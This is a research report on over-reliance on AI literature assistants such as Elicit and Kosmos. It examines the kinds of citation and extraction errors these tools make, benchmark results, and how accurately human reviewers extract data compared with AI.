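# Over-reliance on AI research assistants: human checking as a standard and the calibration of scientists' trust

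## What AI research assistants do and what it means to trust them correctly

AI research assistants are systems built on language models that search the scientific literature, extract data from papers or write summaries with citations. Scientists use them to find papers and to cover more of the literature than they have time to read. Some also use them for systematic reviews, which follow a written protocol for finding and selecting studies, extracting their data and combining the results. The usual test of the output is whether a qualified person who checks it finds it correct, and the result depends a good deal on what the checker already knows.

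In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise a paper he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth recounts the episode in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026). He and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, people living with mental health needs in Manchester and asylum seekers and refugees in Bristol. The participants wrote poems about environmental change, which the researchers analysed to learn what the writers knew and thought about it. The study was qualitative and did not measure memory. The 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper, and the summary also gave the wrong year.

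Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper. If someone else had written it, he says, he could not have known from the summary alone. He says the models have improved since, and that invented references have more or less stopped in his own use. He now encounters overclaims, in which the summary goes further than the real source it cites. These are arguably harder to catch than made-up references because the link leads to a real paper, and only a reader who finds the relevant passage will notice that the summary presents a correlation as a cause.

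### From a question to a cited summary

Elicit is a convenient example of how AI research assistants work because its makers have described both the original plan and the present product. Ought, a non-profit research lab, incubated it, and the company that makes it, also called Elicit, is now an independent public benefit corporation.

When a user types a question, Elicit ranks some 138 million papers by how close they are in meaning to it. It does this using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Language models then reorder the top 1,000 papers by relevance. In the systematic review workflow, as Elicit describes it, the system next screens the papers against a set of criteria, such as "randomised trials only", and excludes any paper that fails one of them. It then extracts defined facts, such as sample size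 or outcome, into a table with a row for each paper. Clicking on a cell shows the passages behind it. Finally, a model writes the report, by default from the 80 papers with the highest screening scores, and Elicit attaches exact quotes from the sources to its claims so that a reader knows where to look.

Each step limits what the next one can use. If the ranking puts an important paper too low, the paper never reaches the table or the report. Opening every citation lets a reader check what the report says, but does little to reveal that the paper is missing.

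The early version did far less. In April 2022, according to Ought (2022), the software reduced a question to keywords, fetched 1,000 titles and abstracts from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, ranked them with two models and kept the top eight. A version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, wrote a one-sentence takeaway from each abstract. The lab first put these takeaways in a column headed "Answer to your question", but renamed it "Takeaway from abstract" because the old heading sounded too strong. Ought advised users to think of the output as 80–90% accurate and to check it against the abstract or full text.

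According to *The Plan for Elicit* (2022), the lab Ought divided literature review into about ten subtasks, including search, summarising, classification, extraction and critique, and set out to supervise each one. It rejected the alternative of training one model on many pairs of questions and finished reviews until it produced "legit-looking reviews". Ought's reason was that the quality of some work is hard to judge from the result alone, and in those cases one has to supervise the process.

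The plan also contains an early warning that output can become easier to read and less accurate at the same time. Ought first generated its one-sentence takeaways by showing GPT-3 a few examples, and the results were often irrelevant, hard to understand or unsupported by the abstract. The lab then finetuned the model, training it further on examples of this task. The takeaways became more relevant and easier to understand, but the model initially made things up more than before. Further rounds of training on better data reduced the fabrications, though Ought did not consider the problem solved.

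Elicit's roadmap ran from literature review in 2022 to any task involving "evidence, arguments, plans and decisions" from 2025 onwards, and the product has roughly followed it. In August 2026 Elicit launched a Research Agent meant to support high-stakes decisions, which draws on trials, patents, regulatory databases and the web as well as papers. Since 30 September, Elicit has also let users run the agent on a schedule. The user reviews the instructions once, and the agent then does the work and emails the updates, so users have less occasion to inspect the steps, though they still can.

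### Trust, reliance and faithfulness

Trust, in this report, is a person's belief that a system's output is correct. Reliance is what the person does with the output, especially whether they accept it. Research on automation has long made this distinction, which *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)* traces to Lee and See, who defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Reliance does not always follow trust. A doctoral student with a deadline may doubt an extracted figure and paste it in anyway, while a colleague who thinks the tool excellent may still check every number because a journal requires it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that trust guides the intention to rely, but so do other factors, such as saving time and reducing workload.

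A questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to whether people use a tool well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour directly, and they stress that people can report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. Two features of those experiments limit how far their results apply to scientists. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers. Most also asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so that the experimenters could see who changed their mind, but a scientist asking about a paper she has not read usually has no answer of her own.

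Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. These definitions assume that an output is either right or wrong and that somebody knows which, but Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that neither assumption is safe for systems that write text, since a long answer can be partly correct. The practical remedy is to apply the terms to single statements. A summary of Illingworth's paper could name the right authors and topic and still contain one sentence that a reader should reject.

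A statement can also be unfaithful, meaning that it disagrees with the source cited for it, or untrue, meaning that it disagrees with the facts. The sentence about the 27% gain was unfaithful because it misreported the study it cited, and it would still have been unfaithful if another study had found exactly that effect of poetry on memory. A faithful summary can be untrue if the study itself is bad. Elicit warns that it summarises the findings of bad studies just as it does those of good ones, and that it has only rough guides to quality, such as citation counts, the journal and details of method. Anyone who can read the paper can check a summary's faithfulness by opening it, but checking its truth requires a judgement about the study's methods and the rest of the evidence, which an exact supporting quote does not replace.

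### Why matching the average is not enough

Calibrated trust is high where the output is reliable and low where it is not. A user cannot reach it by learning the tool's overall accuracy and behaving accordingly, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a research assistant gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A user knows that 70% are right and accepts 70 answers, but picks them at random. The average outcome is as follows, in the two-by-two form that Passi and colleagues use.

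| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right (70) | 49, correct acceptance | 21, under-reliance |
| Answer is wrong (30) | 21, over-reliance | 9, correct rejection |

The user judges 58 answers correctly by accepting 49 right ones and rejecting 9 wrong ones. In general, if a share *a* of the answers is right and the user accepts a share *r* of them at random, the expected share of correct judgements is *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), which here is 0.49 + 0.09. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without looking would judge 70 correctly, so rejecting answers at random is less accurate than accepting them all. Random rejection also leaves the error rate among accepted answers unchanged at 30%, since 21 of the 70 are wrong.

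The acceptance rate alone is a very weak measure of how well users judge an assistant's answers. At the same acceptance rate, a user who could tell right answers from wrong ones would judge all 100 correctly, while a user who accepted every wrong answer would judge only 40 correctly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making (2022)* makes the same argument with an example in which the AI's accuracy and the user's acceptance rate are both two thirds, and the share of correct judgments can range from 33.3% to 100%.

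Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide people's losses into two parts. They compare a person with two ideal decision-makers who have the same information, one of whom must also follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. The difference in performance between the two ideals is the loss from relying too much or too little. The person's remaining loss, called discrimination loss, comes from accepting the wrong items. If the papers contain enough to settle every answer, the random sceptic's 42 misjudgements are all discrimination loss, because 70 was exactly the right number to accept. The credulous user's 30 are all due to accepting too much. The two need different help, since telling the sceptic the tool's accuracy again would change nothing.

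People seem to be only a little better than chance at choosing which AI advice to accept. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices in which the AI was right 75% of the time and participants accepted 69.5% of its advice. Participants were right on only about 64% of trials, compared with the roughly 60% they would have got by accepting advice at random at the same rate.

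Calibrated trust, as defined above, requires knowing both a tool's average error rate and which particular answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward (2026)* calls the first "calibration" and the second "discrimination". It finds that language models are much better at estimating their average error rate than at identifying their individual errors. In its example, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Readers therefore cannot rely on the tool alone to separate right answers from wrong ones.

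Fok and Weld (2023) raise a fair objection to counting every accepted error as a failure of the user. In *In Search of Verifiability*, they imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI, they are acting sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy by whether the AI was expected to do better than the person. This seems right for judging people, and a scientist who accepts a few errors from a very reliable tool need not have been careless. But it assumes that the user knows how reliable the tool is on this kind of question. The count of wrong statements accepted is also still what matters to readers of the resulting review, because they get the errors however sensible the user's strategy was.

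### Three senses of the human-checking standard

The human-checking standard is the view that AI output is good enough when it matches what qualified people produce, satisfies them, or wins their approval. It contains three separate claims, although people often speak of it as one standard.

Human performance can serve as the standard for AI research assistants. In 2022 Ought suggested having people produce systematic reviews with Elicit and testing whether these were indistinguishable from reviews by experts. In May 2026 Elicit reported that its abstract screening kept 97% of relevant papers (sensitivity) and excluded 93% of irrelevant ones (specificity), against 98% and 69% for pairs of human reviewers. These figures are impressive, but they are the company's own. Such a comparison is also less demanding when the human reviewers are less accurate, and an assistant can match their error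 rate while making different errors.

Experts can also evaluate AI research assistants by rating their output. For the February 2025 launch of its reports, Elicit had 17 PhD-level researchers generate reports on 29 questions in their own fields, using Elicit and competing tools, and rate them on qualities such as accuracy, support in the literature and usefulness. Elicit scored highest, with 7.3 out of 10. This method doesn't require a human-written report for comparison. But a rater who has not read the cited papers may give a high score to a well-written report that misrepresents them, so the score may not reflect the tool's accuracy.

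Lastly, human approval can be the safeguard that stops an error before it goes further. Users of Elicit can override its screening decisions, and on the most expensive plan two reviewers can screen the same papers without seeing each other's choices. But both reviewers see the system's recommendation, and if both follow a mistaken one, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

The standard can fail in any one of its three senses while holding in the other two. A tool may make fewer mistakes than trained reviewers, yet a busy user may accept every mistake it does make. A much worse tool may do no harm if its user opens each source. A panel of experts may misjudge both tools, ranking the worse one higher because its reports read better. Good results in one sense are therefore weak evidence about the other two, and a claim that humans have "checked" an AI research assistant means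 little unless readers know which sense is meant.

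## The errors a check has to catch

A check can catch only the errors that its method exposes. Someone who confirms only that each paper cited in a report exists will catch made-up references, but not a wrong number attributed to a real paper.

For a reader, it makes more sense to sort errors by the work it takes to notice them than by how they arose. Developers usually sort them by how they arose, which helps to repair a system, but readers cannot see where a sentence came from. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, which compares Elicit and ChatGPT with human reviewers, uses "confabulation" only for output with no basis in the documents the model received, and "error" for cases where the model mishandles or leaves out data that was there. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined deep research systems, which search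 the web and write long cited reports. In one sentence about Japanese consumers, they counted two claims as hallucinations because nothing passed to the model that wrote the report supported them. The cited web page does discuss some of these points, so a reader who opened the link would have found less to object to.

### Errors a reader can notice without the source

An invented reference is the easiest error to catch. It typically has a plausible title, authors who work in the field and an identifier that leads nowhere, but searching for the title usually shows within a minute whether the paper exists. The search requires no knowledge of the subject, and software can do it. MS-Agent, one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, makes a related mistake. Its final reports sometimes cite the system's own working notes, using codes like "02e74b", instead of the web pages behind them,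 so readers have nothing to look up.

Some wrong numbers can also be spotted from the summary alone. A summary in which 45% of 30 patients improved contains an error, because 13 patients would be 43% and 14 would be 47%. Most wrong numbers can't be caught this way. The 27% in the summary of Illingworth's poetry study was a possible figure, and a reader could find out that it was made up only by checking the paper.

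### Errors that show up in the source

AI assistants often enter wrong numbers when they fill in a table. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that an average of 13.4% of the values extracted with AI were incorrect, and an average of 25.4% for cost figures. To find such an error, a checker has to locate the right figure in the paper, which can take about as long as extracting it by hand.

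A real reference may also fail to support the claim attached to it. One deep research system wrote that the accounting firm PwC US would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a PwC press release. Hirsch and colleagues found that the release confirms the investment but does not contain the percentage, which came from other documents the system had read but not cited. A reader who opens the release and stops after seeing the $1 billion figure will think it supports the whole sentence.

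A conclusion can be broader or firmer than the studies support. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* involving the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the diet was a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease, and that high-quality evidence showed it reduced both risk factors and the disease itself. The systematic review on the question found the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, and rated the evidence as low to very low certainty. The model's sentence looks normal, so a reader has to know which outcomes the trials measured and how good the trials were to see the problem.

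In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. A typical change would turn "the drug reduced symptoms in these patients" into "the drug reduces symptoms". The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Such a change is hard to spot because every word in the new sentence may also appear in the paper.

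### Errors that the cited passage does not reveal

Omissions leave no sentence to check. In *Hallucination vs interpretation*, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer questions about published studies, and in three cases it wrongly answered that a paper gave no reason for using AI. No quote can support such an answer, so the checker has to read the whole paper. To notice that a whole study is missing, the checker has to know the field or search it again.

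Checking every citation can miss a faulty inference drawn from several papers. OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain, and it named two trials, STICH and STICH II. The systematic review that Jung and colleagues used for comparison concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues count this as getting the direction of the effect wrong. Both statements can be true, since a treatment may work even if particular trials failed to show it, and the review's wording covers more than early open surgery. But a doctor would probably take opposite advice from them. Someone who checked the two trials would not learn whether they were the right studies to rely on, or how to weigh them against others.

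### Disagreement is not always error

Counting errors requires deciding what is an error, and two careful readers can extract different answers from the same paper. Long and colleagues tried to distinguish such differences from made-up answers. They had GPT-4o answer the 17 questions that human researchers had already answered about each of 187 papers for a published review of AI in medical education. Some answers are stated in the paper, such as its title or aims. Others require judgement, such as which level of a standard scale the study's learning outcomes belong to.

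The model and the humans disagreed on 769 of the 3,179 answers, or 24.2%. In 583 of these cases, neither answer was inaccurate. Both were complete and justifiable in 330 of them, and in the other 253 one or both lacked detail or chose a neighbouring category. Over the whole set, Long and colleagues found 48 inaccurate answers by the model (1.5%) and 139 by the humans (4.4%). The model's mistakes were omissions and serious misclassifications. The humans sometimes attributed a fact to a paper that did not contain it, but the model never did.

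Counting every disagreement as an AI error would have given 16 errors for each real one. The finding that the model was more accurate than the humans is less secure. Long and colleagues looked for errors only where the two answers differed, so they did not count mistakes that both made. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, first compared the answers with the papers, and two of the researchers then classified the errors. The researchers had also refined the tested model's instructions until its agreement with the human answers stopped improving, an advantage that a scientist with a new set of papers would not have.

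They also ran the extraction twice with a smaller model. The questions on which its answers differed between runs were largely those on which they differed from the humans' answers (the correlation was 0.85 across the 17 questions). Two human teams who answered five of the questions for 30 papers also disagreed on the same ones. If repeated runs give different answers, the question may be ambiguous, and a reviewer can rewrite it before checking anything. Repeating the extraction is less useful for finding mistakes the model makes every time.

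### What the Kosmos evaluation measured

Interpretation matters more when an assistant draws its own conclusions. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research objective from a scientist. It searches the literature and analyses the data for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which each statement cites a paper or the code that produced the result.

In the technical report *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025), the system's developers and their collaborators extracted 102 statements from three Kosmos reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, the literature or an interpretation combining the two. Without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited, expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and marked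 it "Supported" or "Refuted". They found 79.4% of the statements accurate.

The published percentages fit the counts below. The 95% confidence intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
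| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the statements as independent when those from the same report share data and reasoning, and there are only three reports. The gap in accuracy between synthesis statements and the rest is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which also assumes independence. On average, seven of the statements tested from each report were wrong.

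Because the judges did not see the cited sources, they measured whether the statements were true, not whether they were faithful to those sources. A judge could rate a literature statement as accurate after finding support for it anywhere, even if the paper that Kosmos cited was about something else. The 82.1% is therefore weak evidence of how often the cited papers support the statements. The judges also had no label for "cannot tell", which they would probably have needed most for synthesis statements.

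The company claimed more in its announcement than the study showed. In that announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that 79.4% of the system's "conclusions" were accurate. That figure covers statements of every kind, and the synthesis statements, which come closest to conclusions, were accurate much less often. Rodriques and Hinks also warned that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. An accuracy score does not measure this fault, since an irrelevant finding can be correct.

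In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently audited three radiation biology hypotheses that Kosmos had produced. They recomputed each result from the same public data and asked how often randomly chosen genes would do as well.

- **DNA repair and the p53 response.** Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA damage response genes would react more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that responds to such damage. In the four cell lines with complete data the relation was weakly negative, and 75.6% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted.
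- **Two genes in breast cancer cells.** Kosmos proposed that the activity of the genes OGT and CDO1 before radiation would predict how the cells respond. About a third of random genes did as well as OGT. Only 0.39% did as well as CDO1, whose correlation with the response was 0.70.
- **A 12-gene signature for prostate cancer.** The signature ranked patients by their risk of relapse better than about 98% of random signatures, but 37% of these separated high from low risk at least as strongly. The auditors consider the result uncertain.

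"Refuted" seems too strong for the p53 hypothesis. With four cell lines, a perfect ranking in one direction or the other would arise by chance one time in twelve, so these data could not have settled the question either way. Kosmos's mistake was to present them as a discovery. The support for CDO1 also needs new data. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested the hypotheses on the data Kosmos had used, and if Kosmos picked the gene because it stood out in that dataset, their result does little more than confirm the calculation. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how much work it can take to catch a faulty inference. Nusrat and Nusrat had to rebuild the analysis and run thousands of random comparisons. Reading Kosmos's explanation would not have been enough, and they warn that its fluency can hide how weak the evidence is.

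### Error rates in 2026

For more recent systems, the largest test of whole conclusions is SciConBench, which Jung and colleagues built from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a collection widely used as a standard in medicine. By October 2026 the benchmark contained 9,214 questions. A system receives the question behind a review, searches the web and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. Filters block the review and any search results published after it, to keep the system from copying the review's answer.

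A language model splits the conclusion into single facts and marks each as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. If *S* is the share supported and *C* the share contradicted, the conclusion's precision is *S*(1 − *C*). Its recall is the share of facts in the review authors' own conclusions that it covers. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and the benchmark averages it over all reviews.

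The benchmark's dashboard, SciConBench (2026), tracks new models monthly on a fixed set of reviews and on newly published ones. In the September 2026 results, which cover 185 reviews, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 0.411, and the other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The best score at the benchmark's launch was 0.337, on a different set of reviews. Omission remains a large part of the problem. Even the model with the highest recall in September, 0.481, missed more than half of the facts in the authors' conclusions.

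A fact that the review does not mention lowers precision even if it is true and useful, so a score of 0.411 does not mean that 59% of what the model wrote was false. In the launch results, the reviews supported 45.0% of the facts that o3-deep-research wrote, contradicted 6.3% and did not mention the other 48.7%. There is also room for interpretation, as in Long and colleagues' study. The two doctors who labelled a sample of facts for precision agreed on only 69% of them. The review authors' own conclusions score 0.95 when submitted as answers, but this is not a human baseline, because Jung and colleagues did not have a second team of experts write conclusions from scratch.

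The contradictions are the more worrying result. Jung and colleagues also tested three tools that the public or doctors use, and did not block the Cochrane reviews in those tests.

| System | Facts that contradict the review | Conclusions with at least one such fact | Review authors' facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research, reviews blocked | 6.3% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| Google AI Overview | 5.5% | 56.3% | 66.4% |
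| Google AI Mode | 6.2% | 59.0% | 64.8% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.0% | 50.8% | 48.3% |

Even when the error rate per fact is low, most conclusions contain an error because each includes many facts. The one-paragraph conclusions by o3-deep-research had 30 facts on average. If errors fell independently, an error rate of 6.3% per fact would leave 14% of the conclusions (0.937³⁰) without a contradiction. The actual share was 27%, because errors cluster. A reader who spot-checks three facts in such a conclusion will usually find nothing wrong.

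Jung and colleagues read 20 logs of how models had reached their conclusions and found failures of synthesis in 18 and problems with finding or choosing sources in 6, so better search alone would not solve this. Some models claimed that a treatment works even after retrieving the review that called the evidence "very uncertain". Others reported exact effect sizes that no retrieved source contained.

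### How the mix of errors has changed

Early discussion of these tools was mostly about invented references. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 did not exist, compared with 18% from GPT-4. Those rates are out of date because they describe models that wrote references from memory. Current assistants usually search first and cite what they find, which fits Illingworth's experience that invented references have more or less stopped.

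An August 2026 study by Hirsch and colleagues gives the best recent picture of what has replaced them. They ran three leading open-source deep research systems on 20 questions and measured citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation that the cited sources support. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These systems divide the work among several models, or agents, that search, take notes and write. The researchers traced each unsupported statement back from the report to the agent whose output no longer matched its input.

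Hallucinations, meaning content that nothing in the agent's input supported, made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports and 11% in MS-Agent's. Most of the rest were citation mistakes, in which the writer dropped a reference, gave only some of those it needed, or relied on a note that had none. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that does not contain it. The errors of stronger models thus seem to be less often hallucinations and more often citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues point out that this comparison is observational, because the systems differ in more than their models. The labels are also imperfect, since the language model that assigned them agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sampled sentences.

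In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the agent that wrote the reports, although it made mistakes in fewer of its sentences (31%) than the agent that took the notes (71%). Mistakes appeared in 62% of the sampled sentences in AI-Q's summaries of several search results at once, compared with 0.9% in MS-Agent's summaries of single documents and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit's. The models used may explain part of this difference, but in the Kosmos evaluation and the logs that Jung and colleagues read, problems also arose mainly when a system combined sources.

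A wrongly cited claim and an invented one look alike to the person checking, because in both cases the link opens but the linked source doesn't contain the claim. The wrongly cited claim is often true, so the error may seem milder, but the checker has to search for the real source to tell the two apart.

Not all errors become rarer as models improve. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. A scientist who learned in 2023 to check these tools by looking up the references would now find few of the remaining errors.

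## How accurately experts extract facts from papers

Copying facts from papers into a table should be the easiest part of a literature review to mark as right or wrong. For example, a trial's paper normally states the number of patients, so anyone can check it. Researchers who test AI on this task use people in two ways. Some have people do the same extraction and compare the error rates. Others use the human answers as the reference standard, which means they treat those answers as correct and count every departure from them as an AI error, even though the human answers were quite often wrong.

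Organisations that publish systematic reviews have long known that people make mistakes when extracting data. Frequent mistakes include omissions, typing errors and misreadings of the study. Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, and considers this highly desirable for all other data. When reviewers are short of time or money, one person often extracts the data and another verifies them, according to the study protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026).

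### People with and without AI

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran two methods side by side in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one, people extracted the data as usual. In the other, Claude extracted the data and a person verified its answers. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced which answer compared the results. The reviews yielded 9,341 data elements (single facts such as a sample size) from 63 studies.

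| | AI extraction checked by a person | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity: share of reported facts extracted correctly | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value: share of extracted values that are right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Incorrect elements | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The reference standard was also produced by humans. The study's preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls it "enhanced human data extraction".

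People working alone got 11% of the elements wrong, and the most frequent mistake with both methods was missing a fact that the paper reported. The values entered with either method were right about 99% of the time. Someone who checked only the filled-in cells of either table would therefore find an error in about one cell in a hundred and miss most of the table's errors.

The AI-assisted method was about two percentage points more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy do not overlap (90.4–91.6% against 88.3–89.6%), but their width fits a calculation that treats all 9,341 elements as independent. Such a calculation overstates the certainty of the difference, because the elements come from only 63 papers and a confusing paper can cause several mistakes at once.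 The methods differ by about 20 elements with major errors, too few to favour either one.

The 91.0% is also a combined score for Claude and its human checker, so we cannot tell from it how many mistakes the checker removed. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models alone and with people on 107 trials of complementary medicine. Two models alone were at least 95% accurate at extracting data and judging the risk of bias, and adding people raised this to at least 97%. If those figures carry over to other reviews, checkers catch some errors but far from all.

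### Why two accurate methods disagreed so often

The two methods in Gartlehner and colleagues' study agreed on only 77.2% of the elements, which seems low given that each was right about 90% of the time. Most of the gap arises because people and Claude made many of their mistakes on different elements, and each such mistake produces a disagreement. If they never got the same element wrong, their errors would account for 9.0 + 11.0 = 20.0 of the 22.8 percentage points of disagreement.

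The two methods actually disagreed on 22.8% of elements, or about 2,130. The adjudicators must therefore have accepted two different answers for at least 2.8% of elements, or about 260. The true number is higher if both methods sometimes got the same element wrong. The accepted answers probably differed in wording or detail, such as "adults with type 2 diabetes" against "adults aged 40–75 with type 2 diabetes". Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that they used subjective judgement to decide what counted as agreement and how to classify errors.

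If the study had used the human-only answers as its reference standard and counted every disagreement as an AI error, it would have put the accuracy of AI-assisted extraction at 77%, 14 percentage points too low.

### Newer comparisons

The models in this study were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the latest of which came out in June 2024. Published comparisons tend to lag behind the models that scientists use. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) also tested models from 2024, although it was published in April 2026. The protocol mentioned above will test Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, on 100 trials in children, with one team working alone and another checking the model's answers.

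More recent results suggest that omission is still the main problem. In *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* (2026), which reports on a two-year research programme, experts supervised AI systems on large sets of data that people had already extracted. Median accuracy was 100%, but median completeness was 92% (range 85% to 98%). Completeness was lower for papers with many subgroups, dense data or findings that were not statistically significant. In a meta-analysis, leaving out non-significant findings makes a treatment look more effective than it is.

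In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026) found the same pattern when they tested several models on extracting data for meta-analyses. All the models were precise but left out key information. Prompts written for the task improved recall by up to 15%.

Accuracy also varies widely between tasks, which averages don't show. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews* (2026), a review of studies published since January 2025, concludes that AI-assisted extraction is about as accurate as human extraction. But it reports accuracy between 37.0% and 66.7% on some tasks involving regulatory documents and clinical trials.

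### How models exposed errors in the human answers

The usual remedy for human error is to have two reviewers and an adjudicator. *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works on 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. Two statisticians or epidemiologists independently recorded whether each trial tested a drug and how many patients it had randomised, and a third person settled their disagreements.

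Eight small open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then answered the same questions. When at least four of them agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, a fourth reviewer rechecked the abstract. The reviewer sided with the models on 38 of the 88 abstracts rechecked for the drug question and 18 of the 45 rechecked for the number of patients.

Single reviewers matched the corrected answers 89.4% of the time on the drug question and 94.6% on the number of patients. Two reviewers with an adjudicator matched them 96.3% and 98.3% of the time.

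Many of the mistakes in patient numbers came from failing to add correctly. Some abstracts give only the size of each treatment group, so the reader has to add them up, and single reviewers were 23 percentage points less accurate on these. The adjudicator corrected most of the mistakes, after which accuracy was 97% where a sum was needed and 99.9% where it was not. Individual models were only three to six percentage points less accurate when they had to add.

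On the drug question, however, 37 of the 38 corrections changed "drug" to "not a drug". Random slips would have gone in both directions, so the people and the models probably distinguished drugs from other treatments differently. Some of these "errors" may be closer to the differences of interpretation that make up most disagreements in other extraction studies.

In most cases where the models disputed the human answer, the first two reviewers had also disagreed with each other. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.894 this is 96.9%, close to the 96.3% that Courvoisier and colleagues measured.

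In this calculation, 3.1% of the final answers are wrong. In 2.0%, the first two reviewers disagree and the adjudicator picks the wrong answer. In the other 1.1%, the first two reviewers make the same mistake, so the adjudicator never sees the abstract. A review team could catch some of the adjudicator's errors by rechecking every item that needed adjudication. It would need an outside check, such as a set of models, to find the mistakes that both reviewers made.

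The 96.3% figure for human accuracy could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the fourth reviewer checked only answers that at least four models disputed, so mistakes shared by people and models stayed in the reference standard and counted as correct for both. It could be too low because the reviewer could read the models' reasons, which may have swayed doubtful cases in the models' favour. Still, the reviewer rejected the models' answer in more than half of the disputed cases, so they did not simply defer to the models. A fairer test would have shown the reviewer both answers without the reasons and without revealing which answer came from the models.

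### Accepting an answer only when models agree

Courvoisier and colleagues also tried a rule that accepts an answer only if enough models give it and leaves the remaining abstracts to people. They tested every combination of the eight models, and the table shows median results.

| Who decides | Drug question: decided | Drug question: correct | Patient number: decided | Patient number: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
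| One reviewer | 100% | 89.4% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Two reviewers and an adjudicator | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 98.3% |
| At least 3 of 4 models | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| At least 4 of 5 models | 86.6% | 97.8% | 89.9% | 99.2% |

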